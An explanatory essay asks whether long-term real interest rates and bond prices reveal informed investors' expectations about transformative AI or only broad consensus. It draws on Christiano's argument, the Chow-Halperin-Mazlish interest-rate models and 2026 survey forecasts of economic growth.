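# Do financial market prices reveal expert views about transformative AI, or only broad consensus?

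## The question and the argument behind it

Long-term interest rates depend partly on how fast people expect the economy to grow. Some economists therefore treat them as a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, through explosive growth or through a catastrophe for humanity. Critics answer that the price of a thirty-year bond reveals little about expert opinion, because the few investors who understand AI well cannot trade enough, or wait long enough, to move the price. If the critics are right, the price reflects only what most educated people already expect.

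AI developers and long-term bond investors seem to expect different futures. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a March 2026 interview, the economist pointed out that people in San Francisco were moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, on the belief that something like another industrial revolution is coming soon. Halperin argues that long-term interest rates would be far higher if bond investors held that belief with any confidence. Rates have climbed, and the US government's thirty-year inflation-protected bonds yielded about 3% in the summer of 2026. That is high by recent standards but below the 4.40% peak that Advisor Perspectives' *3% Real TIPS Yields* (2026) gives for 1998 to 2001.

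### Bonds, yields and duration

A bond is a loan that the lender can sell. The borrower, here the US government, promises specified payments on set dates to whoever owns the bond at the time. The yield is the yearly return to a buyer who pays today's price and holds the bond until the final payment. A buyer who pays less for the same promised payments earns a higher return, so yields rise when prices fall.

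The real interest rate is the interest rate minus inflation. If a bond yields 5% and prices rise by 2% a year, the lender's purchasing power grows by about 3% a year. Nobody knows what inflation will be over thirty years, so the real rate on an ordinary bond of that length is partly a guess. Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) remove most of the guesswork because their payments rise with inflation. FRED's *30-1/2-Year 3-3/8% Treasury Inflation-Indexed Bond*, a data page of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains that the principal (the sum the government owes at the end) rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index. The yield on TIPS is therefore a real interest rate. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) explains that a buyer at the August 2026 auction earns 2.973% a year above official US inflation for 29 years and six months.

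A small change in a long-term bond's yield causes a large change in its price. At a real yield of 2%, an inflation-protected government bond that makes a single payment in thirty years, worth $1,000 in today's money, costs about $552 (1,000 / 1.02³⁰). If the yield rises to 3%, the price falls to about $412 (1,000 / 1.03³⁰), and the owner loses about a quarter of the investment's value even though the government still promises the same payment.

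Duration measures this sensitivity. It is roughly the percentage by which a bond's price falls when its yield rises by one percentage point. The bond in the example has a duration of about 29, but its price actually falls by 25%, because the approximation gets worse as the change in yield gets bigger.

Investors can use duration to estimate what a bet on transformative AI could earn. Somebody who expects yields to rise can sell bonds short, which means borrowing bonds and selling them in the hope of buying them back later at a lower price. In an example from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), a fund of long-dated TIPS has a duration of 20. If real rates rise by three percentage points, then under the rule the fund loses 60% of its value, and the short seller gains roughly that much.

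### Long timelines or a badly mistaken market

That example comes from a post that Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish published on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2023. They argue that people who expect to be either vastly richer or dead soon have little reason to save, so lenders become scarce and real interest rates should rise. Yet the thirty-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues conclude that either transformative AI is unlikely within the next thirty to fifty years and investors have judged this correctly, or investors are badly underestimating how near it is. In the second case, anyone who knows better can profit by betting that real rates will rise, or can borrow cheaply now and spend the money while it still matters, for example on AI safety research.

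Chow and colleagues also estimate how large the mistake would have to be. Privately held US government debt totaled about $17 trillion, with an average duration of about 4. A rise in interest rates of three percentage points would cut its value by 12%, or about $2 trillion. A little over half of this sensitivity to rates comes from bonds with more than ten years to run, so even if only long-term rates rose, this market alone would lose about $1 trillion. They doubt that sharp investors would pass up a profit opportunity that large.

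Their doubt rests on the efficient market hypothesis, which claims that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market systematically. An investor who thinks a bond is too expensive sells it until the price no longer looks too high. A wrong price can last only if everybody who notices it passes up a profit. Prices can still be wrong under the hypothesis. Chow and colleagues say that the price is almost certainly wrong, but that nobody knows whether it should be higher or lower.

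The hypothesis, as they use it, also does not depend on averaging everyone's opinion. In a reply to a critic, collected in *All of basil.halperin's Comments + Replies*, Halperin wrote that "Market prices are not a democracy." Informed investors, who know or understand something relevant that most others do not, have the most to gain from trading, so they trade, and their trades determine the price.

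Chow and colleagues hedge their argument, calling efficiency a reasonable starting assumption and recommending the argument as one model among several. They grant that rates could be too low because of limits to arbitrage, the costs and risks that stop informed investors from trading until a wrong price is corrected. They also repeat the economist Eugene Fama's caution that nobody can test a market's efficiency by itself. Calling a price wrong requires a theory of the right price, and that theory, here the one linking AI to interest rates, may itself be wrong.

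### Christiano's argument

The case against reading bond prices this way predates the 2023 post and began as an exchange with one of the same economists. In *Three impacts of machine intelligence* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano predicted that AI would speed up economic growth at least tenfold. He gave human-level AI a better than one-in-five chance of arriving within his lifetime. Halperin, commenting on a copy of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the growth forecast plausible but could not reconcile it with the efficient market hypothesis. He argued that thirty-year bonds in the United States, and fifty- and hundred-year bonds elsewhere, paid so little that investors must be expecting slow growth. Keeping both the forecast and the hypothesis would require a more elaborate story, such as a single firm capturing all the gains.

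Christiano's answer takes up only a few sentences. It predates January 2023, since Chow and colleagues already mention the bond position that he describes in it. He agreed with Halperin that investors put little probability on an AI boom any time soon. He added that people who do expect one have plenty of bets open to them, and that he himself was short thirty-year US government debt, as a very small part of a portfolio built around such a boom. What he disputed was how much the bond price means. His reasons, in the order in which he gives them (the numbering is not his), are these:

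1. The horizon is very long and gives almost no feedback. The right price of a thirty-year bond turns on extremely hard factual questions about the coming decades, and an investor who answers them well today will see hardly any sign of it for years.
2. A huge number of traders set the price. It comes out of the supply and demand of all of them together, and any one investor is a tiny part of that.
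3. The trade locks up capital. Money in a bet against long-term bonds may take years to pay, and the investor cannot use it elsewhere meanwhile. Christiano's word for how long is "forever".
4. The trade allows only limited leverage. Leverage means holding a position larger than one's own capital, by borrowing or through futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at a price agreed now. With $1 million and tenfold leverage an investor can sell $10 million of bonds. Without leverage the same investor can sell $1 million, and pushes on the price a tenth as hard.

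Christiano therefore concludes that the price reflects broad consensus about the future of growth and not the views of the "smart money", his phrase for informed investors. Broad consensus here means what most educated people expect, including most investors and economists.

The comment doesn't explain how these reasons fit together. An informed investor can affect a price only by trading, and the effect depends on how much capital is behind the trade. In most markets, good judgment attracts capital. Later in the thread, Christiano gives the example of predicting a company's profits next year. When the results come in, the investors who foresaw them make money, have a record to show, and can invest more. With thirty-year predictions this hardly happens, so people with good judgment about the distant future control no more money than people with bad judgment. Their capital is small compared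 with the whole market, they can't increase it much by borrowing, and they give up other investments while they hold the bet. Many will decide the bet isn't worth making or, like Christiano, will make it a minor part of their portfolio.

The argument applies only to prices whose accuracy will not be known for decades, and is not a general attack on efficient markets. Christiano expects the relative prices of shares to be much more efficient than their overall level, because investors in single companies get frequent feedback.

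The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone. If all four premises are true, informed investors cannot set the price of long-term bonds, but that doesn't show that broad consensus about growth sets it. Other things also move bond yields, including central banks' efforts to control inflation, so the price may not accurately reflect what everyone else thinks about growth.

### What would follow for a forecaster

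Suppose a forecaster has studied AI and puts the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 50%, after already allowing for the fact that most educated people disagree with her. She then sees that long-term real interest rates are low. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate why the dispute matters.

If Christiano's argument fails and informed investors do set the price, low rates are real evidence. They would be unusual in a world where transformative AI is on its way, say with a probability of 0.2, and normal in a world where it is not, say 0.8. Bayes' rule then gives

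0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2,

and her 50% should drop to 20%. She has learned something that her own study of AI could not have told her, namely that people with better information and a great deal of money at risk do not see it coming.

If the argument holds, she learns nothing new from low interest rates. Most educated people do not expect transformative AI soon, whether or not it is coming, so rates would be low either way. If the probability of low rates is 0.8 in both cases, the formula returns the 50% she started with. She had already taken account of what most people think, so lowering her estimate because of the bond price would count their opinion twice.

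Intermediate positions are probably more natural. If informed investors influence the price without controlling it, the probability of low rates if transformative AI is coming might be 0.5, and her estimate would fall to about 38%. So it is useful to ask how much each of Christiano's premises weakens informed investors' influence, as well as whether it is true.

The dispute also affects how to interpret a change in interest rates. Suppose long-term real yields jumped and neither inflation nor central bank policy could explain it. The jump would be an early warning if informed investors set prices, possibly ahead of any public news. But if prices reflect broad consensus, yields will move once pension trustees and economics departments have changed their minds, and by then an observer will have heard the news elsewhere.

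Even if Christiano's argument is right, a forecaster who expects transformative AI soon still has to conclude that bond prices are badly wrong, as Chow and colleagues argue, but that conclusion becomes less surprising. Chow and colleagues find it hard to believe that investors would overlook a trillion dollars. On Christiano's account, the money is difficult to collect, so a bond price that looks wrong to the forecaster is evidence only that few people share her view of AI. She would still have to explain why she disagrees with most educated people, but she had to do that before she looked at the bond market.

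## How beliefs about AI would reach long-term interest rates

Christiano and the economists who disagree with him take for granted that long-term real interest rates would rise if the people who set bond prices came to believe in transformative AI. We can infer a view from a price only if that view would move the price in a known direction, and several economists now think this belief could leave rates unchanged or even lower them.

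### The Ramsey rule

Chow and colleagues start from a formula that economists call the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate over some period, and g is the growth rate of consumption, or people's inflation-adjusted spending on goods and services. ρ (rho) is how heavily people discount the future, and σ (sigma) is how fast an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer.

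The right-hand side is the interest rate at which a typical person is just willing to lend. If σ is 1, a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. Someone who will be 2% richer next year therefore values an extra dollar then about 2% less than one now, so she wants about 2% interest to lend. If σ is 2, she wants about 4%. She also wants an additional ρ to cover her impatience and the chance that she will die before she can collect.

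Explosive growth would raise the real rate by raising g. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and colleagues found no real rate above 5% in their data.

Belief in a higher risk of extinction would raise interest rates by raising ρ. In an example from the same post, a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and expects her usual income if humanity survives. At an interest rate of zero, she would want to borrow $10 because she would repay only $5 on average. She would keep wanting to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%.

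Markets have no history of extinction risk to test this against, so *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), which grew out of the post, draws on research on individuals. When a new AIDS therapy in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The mechanism seems real, but these studies of personal decisions are only indirect evidence of how bond markets would respond to extinction risk.

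Fear of a catastrophe that leaves survivors lowers interest rates. If the economy collapses but the government still pays its debts, a bond is worth more to its owner than in normal times. People who fear such a disaster therefore buy bonds, which pushes rates down. Fear of a catastrophe raises rates, as Chow and colleagues describe, only if people expect extinction or something very close to it.

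Chow and colleagues point out that interest rates would rise even if every household were completely short-sighted, provided that traders in financial markets foresaw the change. Those traders would sell bonds now because they expected other people to want fewer of them later. The effect then depends on whether they have enough money to move the price, which Christiano doubts.

### The 2023 calibration

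Chow and colleagues use a version of the rule that allows for uncertainty about when transformative AI might arrive, with a probability of arrival for each year. Their main probabilities come from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when computers would match the computing power of the human brain. Cotra's 2022 update gave 2040 as the median date for transformative AI. Smoothed out, that forecast is a 2% chance each year until 2030, 3% a year through 2036 and 4% a year through 2052. Chow and colleagues assume that if transformative AI arrives, there is a 15% chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise the economy grows by 30% a year from then on. Without transformative AI, they assume growth stays at 1.8%.

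The thirty-year real rate in this model is 2.8% if transformative AI has no chance of arriving and 5.9% under the Cotra timelines. Shorter timelines raise it further. A 50% chance of arrival within ten years, with the same yearly chance afterwards, adds 6.5 percentage points, and a 50% chance within five years adds 13.0. The probability that AI causes extinction has little effect. Increasing it from 0% to 100% raises the rate under the Cotra timelines only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

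The figure of 2.8% is itself too high, since the actual rate was 1.6% when Chow and colleagues wrote. They answer that such a simple model will get the level wrong, and that the informative number is the difference of three percentage points between the two cases. That seems fair for a difference that large, but it is less convincing for half a point, because nobody knows nearly that precisely what the interest rate would be without AI.

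### A shortcut

Most of this result fits on one line. Let r₀ be the yield if nobody expects transformative AI. A bond that pays one dollar in year T then costs e^(−r₀T) today. Now suppose investors put a probability p on a future in which an extra dollar in year T is worth almost nothing to them, because they are either dead or fabulously rich. They will pay for the bond only for the sake of the other futures, so its price falls to (1 − p)e^(−r₀T). The yield is −ln(price)/T, which works out at r₀ − ln(1 − p)/T. The belief therefore raises the yield by about

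−ln(1 − p)/T.

For a thirty-year bond, a p of 10% adds 0.35 percentage points, 20% adds 0.74 and 50% adds 2.3.

The shortcut gives results close to the published figures. It requires converting each timeline into the total chance that transformative AI arrives within thirty years.

| Timeline | Chance within 30 years | Rise by the shortcut (points) | Rise in the model of Chow and colleagues (points) |
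|---|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 16% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 31% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Cotra (45% by 2043) | 63% | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| 50% within ten years | 88% | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 50% within five years | 98% | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The shortcut gives slightly high rates because it treats an extra dollar as worthless from the day transformative AI arrives, but an economy growing by 30% a year takes time to become rich. If transformative AI arrives in year 25, consumption is just under four times as high by year 30, and an extra dollar still has more than a quarter of its old value. If the AI is certain to kill everyone, an extra dollar really is worthless from that day. In that case, with yearly compounding, the shortcut gives 6.3% for the Cotra timelines, the same as the published model.

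The formula also shows why bond prices cannot reveal whether investors expect transformative AI to go well or badly. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) makes the same point in asset-pricing terms, explaining that a future dollar can be worth nothing both after human extinction, because nobody is left to spend it, and in an economy so abundant that everyone already has all they want. Both possibilities push yields, but not share prices, in the same direction, which makes yields convenient for somebody who only wants to know whether transformative AI is coming.

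The argument depends on an extra dollar being worthless after transformative AI arrives. Each of the main objections describes a future with transformative AI in which an extra dollar keeps or gains value for bond buyers.

### Fear of poverty and new things to buy

Investors who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution, and the simple Ramsey rule leaves this out. If consumption growth follows a bell curve, the rule gains a term:

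r = ρ + σg − ½σ²V

where V is the variance of growth, a measure of how uncertain it is. (Chow and colleagues define σ the other way up in the paper, so their version has 1/σ in place of σ.) The new term has a minus sign because an extra dollar matters most to people when they are poor. A saver cares more about the futures in which she might go hungry than about those in which she has a third yacht.

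A small chance of poverty can cancel the effect of a much larger chance of abundance on the yield. Suppose investors assign a 20% probability to extinction or great riches, and 5% to a future in which they can consume only a fifth of what they otherwise would. With σ at 1, an extra dollar is worth five times its normal value in the poor future and nothing under extinction or great riches. Its average value is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.05 × 5 + 0.20 × 0 = 1, the same as without AI, so the yield does not change.

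In the post, Chow and colleagues tested a pessimistic case by adding a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. The Cotra timelines still raised the thirty-year rate by 2.1 percentage points. But stagnation would not make people poorer than they are now, and the large effects on rates come from futures in which investors lose most of what they have. A whole rich country would lose that much only in something like a second dark age, though an individual investor might lose it if automation ended their career and the profits went to someone else.

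An investor who is sure to get rich may still value extra money if there are new things to spend it on. Nicholas Decker, in an argument reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), gives the example of television, which has become both cheaper and much better. If AI made goods far better without changing their prices, a dollar would buy more enjoyment in the future than it does today, people would want to save more, and interest rates might fall as transformative AI approached. Chow and colleagues accept that this can happen. They credit the economist Philip Trammell with a proof that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however much consumption grows. They also describe an extreme case in which people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, so a boom that lifts everybody equally gives nobody a reason to save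 less.

Neither argument applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates, though by much less. Under the Cotra timelines, the chance of extinction within thirty years is only about 10%. If only this risk affected rates, the shortcut would give a rise of about a third of a percentage point instead of three points.

It is hard to know how much weight new goods deserve. Economic growth has always brought new goods, so if they fully preserved the value of extra money as people got richer, interest rates would never have been related to growth. The evidence suggests a loose connection. AI that can invent things might also shift future growth toward new goods and away from larger quantities of existing ones.

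### Who gets the gains

The Ramsey rule treats the economy as one person. In the post, Chow and colleagues give two reasons not to worry too much about this. Investors influence prices roughly in proportion to their wealth, so even if only a small elite became extremely rich, its wish to spend early would dominate the interest rate. They also doubt that an economy could grow by 30% a year without nearly everyone benefiting.

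Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has reached opposite conclusions in successive papers about what happens when the gains from AI are unequal. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that AI replaces all human labor on the day it arrives, and that households that are richer on that day control more of the AI workers. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital beforehand. Bonds do not count in this competition, so lenders want a higher interest rate as compensation for giving up a chance to get ahead. If control of AI is proportional to wealth, the thirty-year rate under Cotra's probabilities is 12.2%, compared with 7.2% without the competition. Under probabilities from the forecasting platform Metaculus, it is 12.5%, compared with 5.7%.

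If Maresca's race were under way, low yields would be even stronger evidence against short timelines than Chow and colleagues claimed. But households in the model initially save around 80% of economic output, which Maresca admits is extreme. They are also all identical, so none gets ahead of the others by racing.

In the 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), households differ from one another, and the effect reverses. Growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The equity premium, the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, grows from 6% to more than 20%. Bond yields of every maturity fall slightly, even if the economy adopts AI very quickly. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this can happen if AI moves wealth toward people who own risky assets such as shares. If the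 buyers of safe bonds own few shares and live mostly on wages, they can expect to become poorer while the economy booms, so they hold on to their bonds.

This answers the claim that the wealthy elite would dominate. The losers can set the price of bonds only if the winners are unable or unwilling to borrow heavily against their future wealth. That is plausible for a software engineer whose wealth is tied to one company's shares, but less so for a large hedge fund. However, a hedge fund would sell bonds only if it expected their price to fall, and there is no such fall in Maresca's later model.

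*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2025) gives a different reason why AI could lower interest rates. Its model divides the economy into workers, who spend all their wages, and capital owners, who value wealth for its own sake and save more as they get richer. As AI takes over tasks, income shifts toward the owners, and their additional saving lowers the interest rate in the long run. The rate rises first, however, because building the new capital requires heavy investment. A thirty-year yield is roughly an average of the short-term rates that investors expect over the thirty years, so it would reflect both phases, and its direction would depend on how long the building lasts. Workers in the model also end up with higher wages, so bond yields could fall in the long run without anybody expecting to become poor.

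These models show only that a belief in transformative AI could lower rates, not that it would. Caballero's economy settles at a new level instead of growing explosively, and growth in Maresca's later model reaches 11%, well short of 30%. Other forces could raise rates. Andrews and Farboodi mention the textbook one, in which firms that expect AI to make them more productive want to invest more and compete to borrow. But a faster-growing economy might also make US government debt safer, which would lower its yield for reasons unrelated to saving. Still, it is no longer safe to say that every mainstream model predicts the effect on interest rates, as the 2023 post did.

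### Growth and interest rates in the data

If theory can go either way, the historical record might show which effect is larger. Chow and colleagues compared the yields of inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following ten, fifteen and twenty years, and found that higher yields tended to come before faster growth. On that pattern, the American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 pointed to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, but they warn against taking this literally. The periods overlap and the countries move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than data points. In American data that begin in 1999, only four year-end yields had a full twenty years of growth data after them by 2022.

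Chow and colleagues ran a better test in their 2023 paper, comparing professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years with ten-year real rates in 89 countries. On average, each extra percentage point of expected growth was associated with a real rate about half a point higher. The individual estimates range from 0.2 to 1, and nearly all are statistically significant. But changes in expected growth account for at most a tenth of the changes in real rates. A test that used new patents to separate cause from correlation was still unfinished. By December 2024 they were nonetheless writing that higher growth expectations cause higher rates, in an abstract reprinted in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025). Andrews and Farboodi, summarizing the June 2026 version, describe the finding as a positive correlation between real rates and both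 expected and realized growth. They also note that the paper's appendix lists models in which AI growth would leave real yields flat or lower them, including models with new goods.

Other economists have found little evidence of a link between growth and real interest rates. *What is the new normal for the real interest rate?* (Econbrowser, 2015) presents work by James Hamilton, Ethan Harris, Jan Hatzius and Kenneth West, who came away "quite skeptical" that growth is central to long-run real rates. In their long US series, the correlation between growth and real rates across business cycles was +0.23, but it becomes −0.23 without the two cycles that ended in 1920 and 1948. The cross-country evidence is also fragile, since the correlation of 0.42 turns negative without Australia.

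Rachel and Smith estimate in *Are Low Rates Here to Stay* that lower growth expectations could explain about 100 basis points of the recent fall in real rates around the world. Demographic change explains another 90, and changes in saving and investment as a whole matter more than growth.

Chow and colleagues think the skeptics used the wrong interest rates. Few countries had inflation-linked bonds until recently, so most earlier researchers took ordinary interest rates and subtracted a guess about inflation, usually based on past inflation. In September 2023, that method would have put expected US inflation at 3.7%, when professional forecasters expected 2.7%. Short-term rates are also misleading, because a central bank slows the economy when it raises them, so high rates coincide with low growth for a while. Both criticisms seem right and are good reasons to trust the newer estimates more.

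A coefficient of one half instead of one would matter a great deal for ordinary changes in growth, but surprisingly little for explosive growth. After twenty years of 30% growth, people consume 190 times as much. If σ is 0.53, the average of the estimates, an extra dollar is still worth about 94% less to them than it was at the start, so the shortcut holds up well. However, this calculation applies a relationship from countries growing at a few percent a year to conditions nobody has seen.

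### What a low yield rules out

If informed investors set the price of long-term bonds, a low yield is hard to reconcile with a confident belief that transformative AI is close and will make everybody either rich or dead. A 50% chance within ten years should add almost seven percentage points to the thirty-year yield, more than demographics or a savings glut of the usual size could offset. Fear of poverty could hardly offset it either. For it to do so with σ at 1, investors who put 88% on riches or extinction within thirty years would have to expect to live on an eighth of their normal consumption in every other future.

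A low yield is very weak evidence against investors seeing a 10% or 20% chance of transformative AI. Such a belief would raise the yield on a thirty-year bond by 0.35 or 0.74 percentage points, less than the 1.2 points by which the model of Chow and colleagues missed the actual rate in 2022. An investor could also expect transformative AI in forty years, after the bond has made its last payment. Another might expect it in ten years and still want bonds, either for fear that the gains will go to other people or to have savings to spend in a world full of new inventions.

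A higher yield is just as ambiguous. The thirty-year real rate rose by about 1.4 points between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2026. If AI explained the whole rise, the shortcut would give about a one-in-three chance of riches or extinction within thirty years. But a rise with ordinary causes would look the same. Andrews and Farboodi also found that yields tended to fall around the release of major AI models.

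## Experts, informed investors and consensus: how far their views differ

Even if a bond yield revealed exactly what the market expects of AI, it would help settle the dispute between Christiano and the economists only if informed investors expect something different from everyone else. If everyone expects ordinary growth, low yields fit both accounts equally well.

The views of informed investors and most people also have to differ widely for the yield to show whose belief is in the price. By the shortcut, a 5% chance of riches or extinction within thirty years adds 0.17 percentage points to the thirty-year yield, and a 50% chance adds 2.3. If most people believed 5% and informed investors believed 50%, the yield would give a fair idea of which belief was in the price. But if informed investors believed 15%, their belief would add only 0.54 points, which can't be reliably told apart from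 0.17 with a model that missed the actual rate by 1.2 points in 2022.

### Knowing AI and knowing markets

AI experts build AI systems or study them for a living. Informed investors trade on knowledge that most others lack. The broad consensus is what most educated people expect. People in this debate often speak as if the experts and the informed investors were the same people.

An engineer at an AI company may know more about next year's models than any fund manager but never have traded a bond. If all her savings are in her employer's shares, her knowledge has no direct effect on the price of government bonds. Christiano, an AI expert, did trade on his view of growth, but only with a very small part of his portfolio. A bond trader who profits by anticipating when pension funds will buy may get their views on AI from newspapers, which makes them an informed investor on pension funds but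 part of the broad consensus on AI.

Skill at short-term prediction can make people rich quickly. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* described a developer at Preseen, which builds AI forecasting systems, who had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The developer clearly knows something that other traders don't. But the winnings came from bets that paid off within months, so they don't indicate whether the developer has a good estimate of economic growth in 2050.

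Bond prices depend on growth and survival, and forecasting either takes more than knowing what AI will be able to do. An economist who has studied how long factories took to adopt electric motors might predict growth better than an engineer who is right about what every future model can do. So it isn't obvious whose views should count as expert.

### What each group forecasts

The best evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 the team, which includes Halperin, surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics) and 401 members of the American public. The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

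The median respondent in every group expects the US economy to grow by about 2.5% a year in 2025–29. That is close to the recent average of 2.4%, but above the typical forecasts of government agencies and private forecasters, 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. The groups' forecasts differ slightly for 2045–49, for which Karger and colleagues combine the company employees and policy researchers into one group of AI experts.

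| Group | Median growth, 2025–29 | Median growth, 2045–49 | Median growth, 2045–49, if AI progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% a year, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute give, on average, a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for economic growth in the late 2040s is 3.5%, roughly the US rate in its better decades. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the institute's summary of the survey, reports that their reasons include the decades earlier technologies took to raise productivity, an aging population, and the years needed to build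 power plants and data centers. Some added that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth.

Bond yields could not show whether investors agree with the median AI expert or the median economist, because their growth forecasts are too close. The median AI expert expects growth in the late 2040s to be half a percentage point higher than the median economist does. If each point of growth adds half a point to real interest rates, as Chow and colleagues estimate, this difference would raise short-term rates in those years by a quarter of a point and a thirty-year yield by less. The surveyed economists differ more from the official long-run forecasts than from the AI experts.

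### Why an AI company's employees might agree with economists

If the median AI-company employee really does expect 2.5% growth, one version of Christiano's argument is hard to defend. A forecaster who dismisses low bond yields because experts can't move the price would have to explain why the experts give much the same answer as everybody else when asked directly. She could still trust a smaller set of experts, but most people in the industry would disagree with them.

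There is good reason to doubt that the survey captured the industry's views. Karger and colleagues invited about 2,200 people at AI companies, and 30 completed the questionnaire. In Bayesian Investor's *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a participant wonders whether the employees who had seen the least impact from AI were the most willing to take time off work to answer. That is a guess, but it is hard to rule out with a response rate of 1.4%. Karger and colleagues corrected the economists' results for differences between respondents and invitees, but they had too few AI experts to do the same for them.

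The questionnaire may also have nudged everyone toward the same number. It displayed past growth rates prominently, and Karger and colleagues accept that respondents may have stayed too close to them. An engineer with no settled opinion about growth in 2047 might reasonably look at those rates and write down something slightly higher. In that case, the agreement would show that AI experts defer to economists about growth, rather than provide a second, independent opinion.

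Views about AI and views about growth seem only loosely connected. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public, asked questions similar to those in the main survey. Its respondents gave rapid progress a higher probability than the main survey's did, yet their economic forecasts were almost the same. Among the economists in the main survey, disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect the economy accounts for 16% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2025–29, while disagreement about how fast AI will progress accounts for 0.3%. Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty.

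Bayesian Investor objects that nobody can neatly separate the two questions over decades. Economists expect slow adoption because human companies take a long time to reorganize, but sufficiently capable AI could start and run new companies without waiting for the old ones to change. On this view, a person who forecasts rapid AI progress and then a normal economy hasn't thought through what the AI would be doing in the 2030s. This seems to me the strongest reason to distrust the medians as forecasts, though they still show what the respondents believe.

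### The tails

A median conceals people who expect something extraordinary, and bond prices depend on extraordinary outcomes. When Karger and colleagues pooled each group's forecasts, including the uncertainty that individuals reported, AI experts gave a 1.4% chance to growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s, and economists 0.9%. Even if every one of those outcomes made an extra dollar worthless, the shortcut would add about five basis points to the thirty-year yield on the AI experts' figure and three on the economists'. (A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point.)

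These chances are probably too low. Karger and colleagues asked for a middle forecast and for the 10th and 90th percentiles, then fitted a bell curve. Somebody who sees an 8% chance of explosive growth can accurately give 5% growth as their 90th percentile, and the bell curve then makes 30% growth look almost impossible. Yet an 8% chance would add 0.28 percentage points to the yield. The survey can show that few people consider transformative AI the most likely outcome, but it is poorly suited to measuring how many give it an 8% chance.

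The groups differ more if AI progress is rapid. In that case, AI experts put the chance of growth above 10% at 10.4%, about twice the economists' 5.0%. AI experts also disagree more among themselves. Differences between individuals account for 31% of the variance in their forecasts for the late 2040s, compared with 19% for economists.

Bayesian Investor, a superforecaster and investor, gave LEAP a median forecast of 32% growth a year between 2030 and 2050, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%. After twenty years, the economy would be about 260 times as large at 32% annual growth, eight times as large at 11%, and 1.6 times as large at 2.5%. Anyone who expects growth this fast has a reason to sell long-term bonds, provided that an extra dollar is worth less in a richer world.

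This one forecast has almost no effect on the superforecasters' median. In a market, its influence would depend on how much money was bet on it. The survey doesn't record how much respondents invest, or in what, and none of its groups was selected for success as investors. It therefore provides a good deal of evidence about the views of AI experts and educated opinion, but almost no direct evidence about the views of informed investors.

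AI experts and other forecasters have disagreed much more about extinction. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* cites an earlier study in which the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while AI experts put it at 3%, about eight times as high. But even if the entire risk fell within the next thirty years, it would add only 0.10 percentage points to the thirty-year yield on the experts' estimate and 0.01 on the superforecasters'. These effects are so small that the bond market would be almost useless for finding out which group is right.

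### Whose forecasts have been right

Knowledge of AI has helped people predict its progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts with the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

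Some forecasts were far too conservative. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

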